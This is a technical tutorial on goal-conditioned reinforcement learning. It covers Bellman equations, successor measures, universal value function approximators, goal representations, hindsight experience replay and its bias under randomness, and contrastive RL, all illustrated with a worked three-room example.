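# Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning and what training on many rewards teaches an agent about its environment

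## Environments, rewards, goals and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Usually the agent has one task, and everything it learns serves that task. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single agent on many tasks. The agent receives a goal along with its observations of its surroundings, and chooses its actions based on both.

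Training of this kind may give an agent knowledge of its environment as well as a set of skills. An agent can reach one place while knowing little about the rest of its environment, but to reach any place quickly from anywhere, it seems to need some knowledge of what its actions do. Several recent theorems make this intuition precise. Following them requires a few definitions and a small numerical example.

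### The environment

The standard description of an environment is the Markov decision process, which is the basis for most of the field's main textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). It has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. The transition kernel P, also called the dynamics, gives the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

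A reward function r gives a number to each state, action or transition. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 0.35. A policy π is the agent's rule for acting, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. Some papers, such as *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), let the policy depend on the whole history of states and actions. A goal such as "visit A, then B" requires this, because the current state alone does not show whether the agent has already been to A.

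The states, actions and transition kernel describe the world, and only the reward function describes the task. Goal-conditioned training repeatedly changes the task by changing the reward function, while the world stays the same.

The example is a building with three rooms, A, B and C. Its whole kernel fits in a table:

| Room and action | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, "door" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
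| C, "stay" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, "back" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, "across" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, "back" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, "across" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The door in C is the only random part of the environment. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches its goal room, and the episode (one run of the task) then ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

### A goal is a reward function that the agent receives as input

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues, defines a goal as a compact code that the agent takes as input, paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. The multi-goal problem then differs from the ordinary one only in having a set of reward functions instead of one. In the three-room example, the code for "go to A" can be the letter A, and the reward r(s′,A) is 1 if the new room s′ is A and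 0 otherwise.

An all-or-nothing reward like this defines an indicator goal, the most common kind, but the definition doesn't require rewards to be all-or-nothing. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) allows any function of the state, including a smooth bump that gives more reward the closer the agent is to a point. This matters later because families of reward differ in how much they can teach an agent about the kernel.

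A goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g) takes the state and the goal and returns an action, or probabilities over actions. Its score on goal g is the expected discounted reward

J_g(π) = E[ r(s₁,g) + γ r(s₂,g) + γ² r(s₃,g) + … ]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow the starting state, and E averages over the chances in the kernel and in the policy. Letcher and colleagues ask for a policy that maximises J_g for every goal separately. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, instead averages the reward over a distribution of tasks and maximises the average. With a policy free to behave in any way at all, and a finite list of goals that each turn up with some probability, the two aims have the same solution, because nothing the agent does under goal A costs it anything under goal B. A neural network of limited size has no such freedom. It uses the same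 weights for all goals, and it can score well on average while doing badly on a goal that seldom comes up.

### Values and the Bellman equation

The value V^π(s,g) is the discounted reward an agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows π towards g. The Q-value Q^π(s,a,g) is the same quantity with the first action fixed to a, whatever the policy would have chosen. (A single network that estimates such values for all goals in a set is a universal value function approximator, the subject of the next section.)

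Q-values obey a recursion, and deriving it takes only a few lines. Write out the sum of rewards that follows action a in state s. Its first term is the reward for arriving in the next state s′. Every later term carries at least one factor of γ. Take that factor out, and what remains is exactly the sum that an agent starting in s′ would collect, which averages to V^π(s′,g). Now weight each possible next state by its probability:

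Q^π(s,a,g) = Σ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s′,g) + γ V^π(s′,g) ], summing over s′

This is the Bellman equation. The value of an action is the reward for reaching the next state plus the discounted value of that state, averaged over the states the action may lead to. V^π(s′,g) is the average of Q^π(s′,a′,g) over the actions a′ that the policy might take in s′. For the best possible policy, it is the largest of those Q-values. If the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, the second term is zero when s′ is the goal.

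Take goal A, and an agent standing in C that then acts as well as possible. From B, "across" leads to A with certainty, so B is worth 1. The door leads straight to A with probability 0.7, and to B with probability 0.3, where the agent has one more step to go:

Q(C, door, A) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.97

Staying in C only wastes a step, and is worth 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.873. The agent should take the door.

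The kernel P appears in the Bellman equation as a multiplier. Reinforcement learning normally treats P as fixed, even if unknown, and solves the equation for Q. Much of the theory in later sections comes from holding Q fixed and solving for P instead.

### Where the agent will be, apart from what it earns there

A value depends on both which states the agent will visit and how much reward it gets in each. The successor measure separates the visits from the rewards. For a fixed policy, it is the discounted distribution of the states the agent will visit from a given starting point. Peter Dayan introduced the finite version in 1993 as the "successor representation", and Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) extended it to continuous spaces in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*.

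With finitely many states it is a matrix. Let P^π hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the policy π. The probabilities for t steps are then the t-th power of P^π. Discount each power, add them all up, and the result is a geometric series with a closed form:

M^π = I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + … = (I − γP^π)^(-1)

Here I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the agent's initial time in its starting state. The entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted time an agent starting in s spends in s′.

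Suppose an agent in the three rooms always takes the door from C, walks back to C from A or B, and never stops. Its row for C is 3.32 for A, 1.42 for B and 5.26 for C. These add up to 10 because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9). Some papers, such as *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024), multiply the entries by 1 − γ to get a probability distribution, which here is 0.33, 0.14 and 0.53.

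If R lists the reward for being in each state, the values of policy π are V = M^π R. The matrix M^π does not depend on the reward, so it gives the policy's values for every reward function. A larger matrix, with rows and columns for state-action pairs, gives Q-values in the same way, and *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) starts from that version.

In the three-room example, the agent receives its reward on arrival, so the calculation replaces R with r̄, the average reward the agent will collect on its next step, as in the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). It also omits transitions into the goal room, because the episode ends there. For goal A under the best policy, this leaves rooms B and C and one transition, from C to B with probability 0.3. The matrix row for C is then 0.27 for B and 1 for C. The average next-step rewards are 1 from B and 0.7 from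 C, so the value of C is 0.27 × 1 + 1 × 0.7 = 0.97, the same value the Bellman equation gave.

Blier and colleagues caution that M^π is defined for a single policy. A goal-conditioned agent changes its policy with its goal, so its values for different goals do not come from one common matrix. One also cannot add these values to find the best policy when several states give reward at once. A later section describes how methods that try to handle every reward with one learned object deal with this.

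### Learning with and without a model

Zhu makes the usual distinction between model-based and model-free methods. Model-based agents learn a predictive model of the environment, or are given one, and use it to plan or to improve a policy. Model-free agents learn a policy or a value function directly from experience, without building an explicit model.

In the three-room example, a model-based agent goes through the door a few hundred times, counts where it lands, and estimates probabilities close to 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. It can then solve the Bellman equation for any goal without taking another step. A model-free agent keeps a table of Q-values and slightly adjusts one entry after each move. With goal A, each trip through the door moves the entry for "door" towards 1 if the agent landed in A, and towards 0.9 if it landed in B (once it has learned that B is worth 1). Over many trips the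 entry settles near 0.97, but the agent never stores the probability 0.7 itself.

Letcher and colleagues point out that ordinary model-free policies and values are tied to their reward functions, which makes them hard to reuse without more data. A model of the environment can be reused, but accurate models of real systems are hard to learn, and planning with an inaccurate model produces poor plans. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent can do without a model because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues against this view.

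The successor measure falls between model-free and model-based methods. An agent that learns it never has to generate imagined future states, but inverting the full matrix M^π recovers P^π, the transition dynamics under policy π.

### Three claims about world models

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a world model is an approximation of the transition kernel. The term is used more loosely elsewhere, and Zhu lists video generators, learned simulators and predictors of future actions among the things called world models. Even under the narrower definition, "the agent has a world model" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

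One claim is that the model is *encoded* in the agent's behaviour or values, meaning that the policy or the Q-values determine the kernel, at least approximately, and an outsider could work it out from them. The 0.97 above is a small example. Someone who knows that the door opens only onto A and B, and that B is worth 1, can call the unknown probability p, solve p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.97, and get p = 0.7. Richens and colleagues prove a similar result for policies, and Cifuentes extends it to agents that act partly at random. In both cases the outsider can query the agent but not look inside it. The claim is only that the behaviour or values contain information about the kernel, and Richens and colleagues state explicitly that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model for anything, including planning.

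Another claim is that the model is *decodable* from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers test this by training a probe, a deliberately simple and usually linear function, to predict some feature of the world from the activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set conditions that rule out trivial successes. For example, if the input already specifies which room the agent is in, finding the room in the activations is no evidence of learning. Their definition requires less than a kernel, because it covers the present state of the world and leaves the effects of actions for later work.

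Encoding and decodability can each occur without the other. Li and colleagues mention a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table, and they see no use in saying it has a model of the game. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might have learned the dynamics well and still fail at its goals because of planning errors. A probe could then find knowledge that the agent's behaviour does not show.

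The strongest claim is that the agent *plans* with the model, meaning that it uses the model's predictions to choose its actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that failing to distinguish the model from the planner hides whether a failure came from wrong dynamics or from a wrong objective or search. Finding a model in the network's activations does not show that the agent uses it, because later layers may ignore it. Researchers can test for use by changing the representation and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them guide its actions. Their agent met all three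 conditions, which is good evidence that planning can arise without a built-in model, though it comes from one architecture and one game.

### The question

Suppose the agent in the three rooms has a single goal, room C. "Back" reaches C in one step from either A or B, so the door is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 however often it leads to A. Even perfect Q-values for this goal therefore don't reflect the 0.7 probability that the door leads to A. Researchers use the term value equivalence for the general situation in which different environments yield the same values. If room A is added as a goal, the door's value for that goal is 0.97, which is only consistent with a probability of 0.7.

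Two goals were enough here because the building is tiny and its layout was known in advance. It is much less clear what would be enough if there were thousands of states, if each action had several possible outcomes, if the values were imperfect, or if only the agent's choices could be observed. When does learning to reach many goals amount to learning how the environment works?

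## One value function for many goals

The simplest way to give an agent many goals is to keep a separate table of values for each. In the three-room example, each table has six Q-values, one for each pair of room and action, so the three goals require eighteen. A universal value function approximator (UVFA) replaces the tables with a single function, so that what the agent learns about one goal can improve its estimates for another. Two earlier systems also learned about many goals at once, but they kept separate values for each.

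### From tables to demons

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, considered agents whose target state changes over time, as a delivery robot's does. Her algorithm, DG-learning, estimates DG(s,a,g), the expected number of steps from s to g if the agent starts with action a and then acts as well as possible. A companion paper by Kaelbling, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, gives the recursion. DG is 0 if s is already the goal, and otherwise

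DG(s,a,g) = 1 + Σ P(s′|s,a) min DG(s′,a′,g), summing over s′ and minimising over a′

This is the Bellman equation with steps to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. From room C, an agent that takes the door reaches A in 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 steps on average.

The goal has no effect on where an action leads. After a single move from s to s′, the agent can therefore update its estimates for every goal, whichever one it was pursuing at the time. Kaelbling found that, with these all-goals updates, DG-learning needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary Q-learning to cope with changing goals. However, it takes more memory and computation. Its table has an entry for every combination of state, action and goal, which comes to 400 million for 10,000 states and four actions if any state can be a goal. To reduce these demands, Kaelbling stored exact values only for nearby goals and had the agent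 steer towards landmark states to reach distant ones. On a small grid, this version ran over three times as fast and learned more quickly at first, but its final performance was somewhat worse.

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) dropped the restriction to target states. Its system runs many independent learners, called demons, on one robot's stream of experience. Each demon learns a general value function, the answer to one question about the future. Four things define the question: a policy, a reward for each step, a rule for when to stop, and a final reward on stopping. Suppose the question is how long the robot can drive before it hits something. The policy is to go forward, each step earns 1, the final reward is 0, and the count stops when the front proximity sensor passes a threshold. The value is the number of time steps to the obstacle. Sutton and colleagues proposed these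 functions as a general format for knowledge about the world because the robot can check each one against its later experience.

Some demons predict the results of a fixed policy, and others learn the policy that maximises their own reward. In one experiment, the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight came close to the best possible performance. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so learning eight skills took only four times as much data as learning one. Thousands of demons could run at once on a laptop. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) mentions an earlier demonstration of thousands of accurate real-time predictions, though only about the policy the robot was following.

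But each demon has its own weights, so answering a new question requires training a new demon from scratch, even if the question is almost the same as an old one.

### State and goal as inputs

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the collection of demons with one function, V(s,g;θ) or Q(s,a,g;θ), where θ are the weights of a neural network. The goal g can be any input the network can take, such as a pair of coordinates or an image of the target state.

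In the simplest design, a single network receives the state and the goal joined into one long vector and outputs the value. The two-stream design uses one network to turn the state into a list of n numbers φ(s), its embedding, and another to turn the goal into a list ψ(g) of the same length. A simple function then combines them, usually the dot product:

V(s,g) = φ₁(s)ψ₁(g) + φ₂(s)ψ₂(g) + … + φₙ(s)ψₙ(g)

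The single network can use the goal from its first layer onwards. In the two-stream design, the goal doesn't affect how the network processes the state, so φ(s) must contain all the information that any goal might require. But the agent can compute φ(s) once and combine it with any number of goals.

When goals are states, the two streams can share their early layers. Schaul and colleagues also describe a symmetric version, with φ = ψ, for environments where getting from s to g is as easy as getting back. Even the three-room example isn't symmetric, because the value of goal A from room C is 0.97, while the value of goal C from room A is 1.

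### Why values for unseen goals are predictable

The best achievable values for all starting rooms and goals in the example are:

| Start | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1 |

(An agent that starts in its goal room has to arrive there again. That takes two steps for A or B, but in C the agent can just stay.)

Two numbers per room and two per goal reproduce the table exactly:

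| Room | φ, as a start | ψ, as a goal |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.9, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0.9) |
| C | (0.3, 0.7) | (1, 1) |

For instance, φ(C)·ψ(A) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.97. The smallest embedding length that reproduces a table exactly is its rank, which is 2 here. The door in C leads to A with probability 0.7, as crossing from B would, and to B with probability 0.3, as crossing from A would, so the bottom row is 0.7 times the row for B plus 0.3 times the row for A. A table this small gains nothing from factorisation, but with 1,000 states, 1,000 goals and n = 7, the embeddings contain 14,000 numbers instead of a million.

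Now suppose the agent has never tried to reach B from C, so the 0.93 is missing. The other two entries in that row still determine φ(C) = (x, y), because 0.9x + y = 0.97 and x + y = 1 have only one solution, x = 0.3 and y = 0.7. The missing value must be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93, which is correct. The calculation depends on knowing that two numbers per embedding are enough, because with three, any value would fit the gap.

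The door's probabilities appear in φ(C) only because of a convenient choice of embeddings. Multiplying every φ by an invertible matrix A, and every ψ by the transpose of A's inverse, changes the embeddings but leaves the table the same. A later section covers what the values themselves determine about the kernel.

In larger environments the rank is rarely this low, but a small n often gives a close approximation. One reason is that neighbouring goals have similar values. If the agent can get from goal g₁ to goal g₂ in k steps, it can reach g₂ by going to g₁ first, so V(s,g₂) is at least γᵏV(s,g₁). If the way back also takes k steps, the same bound holds with the goals swapped. With γ = 0.9, the values of two goals one step apart in each direction never differ by more than about 10%, wherever the agent starts.

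The successor measure suggests another reason. If an agent wanders at random with a symmetric matrix P^π of one-step probabilities, some patterns over the states, such as "left half against right half", hardly change in one step, while finer ones vanish almost at once. A pattern that shrinks by a factor λ at each step has weight 1/(1 − γλ) in (I − γP^π)^(-1). With γ = 0.9, the weight is about 8.5 for λ = 0.98 and 1 for λ = 0, so a few broad patterns dominate. This argument holds only for a fixed policy, but it agrees with a result from Schaul and colleagues, who factorised the table of best values for a four-room grid-world with n = 3. One factor seemed to separate the middles of rooms from the corners, and the other two together seemed to encode which room the agent was in.

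A close fit to the values doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though. In the three-room example, the best factorisation with one number per room and one per goal gets every entry right to within 0.06. But it has to rank the starting rooms in the same order for every goal, so it can't represent that B is the better start for goal A and A is the better start for goal B. Schaul and colleagues saw less harmful errors in their grid-world, where the policies were already as good as optimal at a low rank, while the value estimates kept improving as the rank increased.

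### Two ways to train the function

One training method starts from values the agent has already learned. Schaul and colleagues let a Horde learn Q-values for a set of training goals and put them in a table with a row for each observed state and action and a column for each goal. They factorised the table to get a target embedding for each row and column. They then trained one network to predict the row embeddings from states and actions, and another to predict the column embeddings from goals. In a test with true values in the table, this method learned about ten times faster than training both networks together directly on the values.

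Factorisation can fill in a missing entry, such as the 0.93 above, but only for a goal that already has a column. For a new goal, the agent depends on the goal network to turn the goal's description into a suitable ψ(g). *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of generalisation as relying on a network's ability to interpolate between task descriptions.

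The other route needs no table. The agent picks a transition (s, a, s′) from its experience, picks a goal g at random, and moves its estimate Q(s,a,g) towards

r(s′,g) + γ max Q(s′,a′,g), maximising over a′

with no γ term if s′ is the goal. This is the Bellman equation with one observed next state in place of the average, and the method is called bootstrapping because the target contains the network's own estimate. It became the usual basis for later work, including *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), which adds a way to learn from failed attempts that the next section explains.

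### The original experiments

Schaul and colleagues mostly used small grid-worlds, including Lava World, where some squares are deadly and doors lead from room to room. They scored policies on a scale from 0% for random behaviour to 100% for the best possible policy.

| Environment | Training goals | Held-out goals | Result on held-out goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava World, one room | half of all states | the other half | useful policies |
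| Lava World, three rooms | 12, with values from a Horde | 25 | mean squared error 0.4 (0.6 on training goals) |
| Four rooms | goals in three rooms | goals in the fourth | policy quality 24% (± 8) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 29 pellets | 5 pellets | value maps similar to a Horde's |

In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, each goal was to eat a particular pellet, and the agent received the pellet's screen coordinates. The researchers trained 150 demons on the screen images, built the UVFA from 29 of them, and visually compared its predictions for five other pellets with the values that demons had learned directly. Based on preliminary tests, they described the resulting policies only as decent. The grid-world results are better evidence that a UVFA can estimate values for goals that lie between those it was trained on.

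Pretraining on some goals also sped up learning on new ones. In a three-room Lava World, a UVFA pretrained on one set of goals did well on a new set after about 1,000 samples, compared with 100,000 for a network trained from scratch.

### Where generalisation fails

The fourth-room result shows how quickly performance falls outside the region of the training goals. The agent had some information about that room, because it had already seen states there and the two streams shared features, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap between random and optimal behaviour.

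Values can also change abruptly between goals that look alike. Two goals on either side of a thin wall might have coordinates that differ by only a few centimetres. If the agent is one step from the first goal and 21 steps from the second by the only route round the wall, their values are 1 and 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. The bound on neighbouring goals still holds because it depends on the number of steps between them, but a network that takes coordinates as input tends to give both goals similar values unless its training data include enough goals on each side.

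With bootstrapping, the target for one goal depends on estimates for the same goal at other states, and the agent may never have pursued that goal from there. If an estimate is too high, the maximum tends to select it and pass it back to earlier states. Schaul and colleagues found bootstrapping prone to instability, and sometimes needed much smaller learning rates or a more restrictive output function. In one experiment they replaced the dot product of the two embeddings with γ raised to the distance between them, which cannot exceed 1. The agent then generalised well as long as it had trained on about a quarter of all state-goal pairs, although its policies were still not optimal.

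Divergence is still a problem. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 512 goals in Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode. The network's Q-values frequently diverged until the researchers forced every estimate to lie between 0 and 1.

Their network, LEO, takes only the state as input and outputs Q-values for every goal at once, which allows all-goals updates in a single pass. *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) had used the same idea for goals laid out on a grid. LEO trained only 34% slower than a network that updates one goal at a time, and 264 times faster than a network that has to be run separately for each of the 512 goals. It did better than networks that take the goal as input on many hard goals, but often worse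 on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues attribute this weakness to late fusion, which makes the network compute Q-values for all 512 goals when the agent needs only one. LEO also has no output for goals outside its list, so it can't generalise to new goals as UVFAs were designed to do. Their best agents combine LEO with a network that takes the goal as input.

### Ways to specify a goal

Most research uses a target observation, or part of one, as the goal. An image is easy to obtain, but it usually specifies too much. A photograph of a packed box specifies the lighting and the position of every item, when the goal is only to have the items inside. A target image would be useless in Craftax because the agent never sees the same world twice and the goals are conditions, such as having five pieces of wood.

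Matthews and colleagues note that goals are increasingly written in natural language, especially in robotics, where vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many final states can satisfy an instruction like "wash up the dishes". Other researchers write goals as formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "eventually visit A, and never enter B before that". These formulas can express order and prohibition exactly, which a single target state can't.

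Interpolation is harder when goals are expressed in language or logic, because a small change in wording can greatly change the value. From room C, "reach A" is worth 0.97, but "reach A without entering B" is worth only 0.7, since the agent fails whenever the door leads to B. If a goal network represents these goals similarly because they share most of their words, its value estimate will be wrong for at least one of them.

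### What a goal encoding should contain

Researchers have recently tried to find a goal encoding that makes the agent's job easier. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) describe a goal by its temporal distances from all states, where the distance is d(s,g) = log_γ V(s,g). They count starting in the goal state as immediate success, so a goal's distance from itself is 0. With distances listed from rooms A, B and C, the code for A is (0, 1, 1.29) and the code for B is (1, 0, 1.69). Park and colleagues prove that such a code contains enough information for an optimal policy, because only the goal has distance 0 and the code therefore identifies it. They also prove that two images of the same underlying situation get the same code, even if irrelevant details differ.

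A large environment has too many states for a full list, so Park and colleagues train a two-stream value function and use its ψ(g) as the goal code. They tested this on OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks in which agents learn from a fixed set of recordings. On 13 tasks without images, average success rose from 34% with raw goals to 41% with the goal code. But on two image-based puzzles, agents with raw goals succeeded 22% and 65% of the time, while every agent with a separately learned goal code scored zero. Park and colleagues traced this to late fusion as well. A plain agent also dropped to zero when it had to process the state and goal images separately.

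An encoding of the goal can preserve values exactly and still lack the information needed to choose an action. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a line of integers that can step left or right. The value of a goal g depends only on its distance |s − g| from the agent's position s, so an encoding that keeps just this distance gives exact values. But the goals s + 1 and s − 1 then have the same code, even though they require opposite actions. If the two goals are equally likely, the code is missing one bit of information about the right action, which no amount of training can recover.

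Hyeon and colleagues measure this loss as I(A;G|S,Z), the information that the goal G provides about the best action A beyond what the state S and the code Z provide. In their tests on robot tasks with cubes, policies that used codes from a value function did much worse than policies that learned their codes while learning to act, even though the value estimates correctly rose towards the goal. The theorem of Park and colleagues still holds, because their code depends only on the goal and has to give the right distance from every state, so it can't merge s + 1 with s − 1. The faulty code also depends on the current state and only has to give the right value there, so it can merge them.

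Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* They computed exact temporal distances in OGBench's mazes and gave them to the agent in place of learned codes. Six of nine comparisons showed no clear difference, and the other three were split. They then tried codes made of random numbers, fixed for each square of the maze. In a large maze, a simulated four-legged robot succeeded 32% of the time with random codes, 30% with exact distances, 32% with learned codes and about 16% with raw goals. Codes therefore helped, but apparently only by making goals easy to tell apart.

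Improving the description of the agent's own position had a much larger effect. When Sakib and colleagues added sine and cosine functions of the robot's coordinates to its observations, success in the same maze rose from 32% to 84%. With these features, learned goal codes added another 13 percentage points over raw goals.

The experiments cover navigation without images, and the gains did not carry over to manipulation tasks. The experiments also provide little evidence about new goals. A random code can label a goal seen in training, but it doesn't relate an unseen goal to its neighbours, which generalisation requires.

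## Training when most goals are never reached

A goal-conditioned network needs examples of success to learn from, and with indicator goals the agent may never produce one. Until the agent reaches the goal, every reward it records is 0. If its value estimates also start near 0, the bootstrapped target r + γ max Q is near 0 too, and training barely changes the estimates.

*Hindsight Experience Replay*, by Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, illustrates the problem with a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the goal is to match a random target string. Anyone who knows the rules can just flip the bits that differ. But there are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits, and an episode of 40 flips passes through at most 41 of them. A deep Q-network, the standard neural-network version of Q-learning, learned the task only for strings of up to 13 bits. Rewarding the agent for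 visiting new states doesn't help, because it already visits many and the space is too large to explore.

Continuous environments have the same problem. Blier and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that with noisy movements in n dimensions, the chance of getting within a distance ε of the goal is proportional to εⁿ. In six dimensions, halving ε makes success 64 times less likely. An ordinary UVFA could no longer learn in their six-dimensional test environment.

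### Learning from the goals an agent did reach

An agent that misses its goal still ends up somewhere, and its actions were a good way to get there. Hindsight experience replay uses this fact in four steps:

1. Choose a goal g and run an episode with the policy π(a|s,g).
2. Store each transition (s, a, s′) with g and the reward r(s′,g).
3. Pick some states that the agent reached in the episode. Treat each one as a goal g′, and store the transitions again with g′ and the reward r(s′,g′).
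4. Draw transitions at random from the store and update the Q-values as usual.

Like Kaelbling's all-goals updates, the method works because the goal doesn't affect where an action leads. It also requires an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn about one goal from actions the agent chose while pursuing another.

Suppose an agent starts at 0000 with the goal 1111 and has time for three flips. It ends at 1101, so it fails. Relabelling the episode with the goal 1101 gives:

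| Transition | Reward for goal 1111 | Reward for goal 1101 | Q-value for goal 1101 after repeated replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 → 1000 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1000 → 1100 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1100 → 1101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 0.9, the values in the last column are correct. The agent still has no example of reaching 1111, but its network uses the same weights for all goals, so it can learn from many relabelled episodes that flipping a mismatched bit helps. With relabelling, the deep Q-network solved the task for up to 50 bits.

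Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. A standard algorithm for continuous actions solved none of these tasks from all-or-nothing rewards, but with relabelling it solved all three almost perfectly. For the lifting task, half of the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper. On a real robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with noisy observations. They also tried rewarding agents for bringing the object closer to the target, but no agent solved any task with these rewards. Some learned not to touch the box at all, because a clumsy push lowered their reward.

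The best extra goals were states the agent reached later in the same episode, with four or eight per transition. Agents also learned faster when they practised many goals, even if the researchers cared about only one. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) extends relabelling from single states to sets of states.

### Why relabelling misjudges chance

When the outcome of an action is partly random, relabelling makes lucky outcomes look reliable. Suppose an agent in the three-room example takes the door from C 1,000 times in one-step episodes, 500 times with goal A and 500 times with goal B, and lands in B 300 times. Its records then contain 800 transitions with goal B, of which 500 are original attempts, 150 of them successful, and 300 are relabelled copies, all successful. The door appears to lead to B 56% of the time (450 of 800), when the true figure is 30%. If the agent knows that A is one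 step from B, it will value the door at 0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.9 ≈ 0.96, instead of the correct 0.93.

*Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Schroecker and Isbell, 2020) explains the general cause. The Bellman equation averages over next states drawn from P(s′|s,a). Relabelling chooses the goal after the outcome, so for a given goal g the agent in effect samples from P(s′|s,a,g), the probability of s′ given that the episode went on to reach g. Its values are then correct for a different transition kernel, which gives more probability to next states that tend to lead to g. Calculating the door's probability from these values would give 0.56.

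This error can lead to a bad policy. Blier and Ollivier consider an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. With 100 states, this action reaches any given goal 1% of the time. If half of the records are relabelled copies, its apparent success rate is about 50%, and the agent will prefer it to a ten-step route that always reaches the goal, whose value is only 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. They prove that relabelling always overvalues this action, and their test agent learned to choose it every time. They also prove that relabelling is unbiased in deterministic environments where every goal is reachable from every starting state. If s′ is certain, learning which goal the agent reached can't change the probability of s′. This fits the method's success with simulated robots.

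One way to remove the bias is to choose goals independently of outcomes. All-goals updates do this for a finite list of goals by including those the agent missed. For continuous spaces, Blier and Ollivier split the update into two parts. One part always raises the value of the goal that the agent's current state satisfies, so learning doesn't depend on reaching a chosen goal by chance. The other part applies the Bellman equation, without its reward term, to a randomly drawn goal. This method is unbiased but noisier than relabelling, and they tested it only in toy environments. *USHER* (2022) keeps the relabelled goals but weights the records to cancel the bias, which raised success rates in several random environments.

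Using states the agent reached later as goals in a Bellman update introduces bias. For a fixed policy, though, these states are valid samples of where an action leads, because each outcome appears as often as it really occurs. Schroecker and Isbell therefore train a network on them to estimate the distribution of future states, and use its estimates to improve the targets for Q-learning.

### A critic that predicts the future

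*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the same distribution with a classifier. For a state s and action a from the agent's records, the positive example is the state t steps later, where t is random and each value is γ times as likely as the one before. The negative example is a state that came after a randomly chosen point in the records. The classifier receives s, a and one of these states, x, and predicts which kind of example x is. Its score is the dot product of two embeddings, f(s,a,x) = φ(s,a)·ψ(x).

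Because the random delays match the discounting, the positive examples follow the normalised successor measure, p(x|s,a). The negative examples follow p(x), the overall distribution of future states. If both kinds are equally common, the probability that x is a positive example is p(x|s,a) / (p(x|s,a) + p(x)). The classifier's score represents the logarithm of the odds, so the optimal score is

f*(s,a,x) = log [ p(x|s,a) / p(x) ]

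If the agent can collect the reward again after reaching its goal g, p(g|s,a) is the Q-value multiplied by 1 − γ. Since p(g) is the same for every action, the action with the highest score also has the highest Q-value.

Suppose that in room C, the agent in the three-room example chooses at random between the door and staying, and that it always returns to C from A or B. Room A then makes up 26.6% of the discounted future after "door", 21.7% after "stay", and 23.3% overall. For goal A, the optimal scores are log(0.266/0.233) = 0.13 for the door and log(0.217/0.233) = −0.07 for staying, so the agent should take the door.

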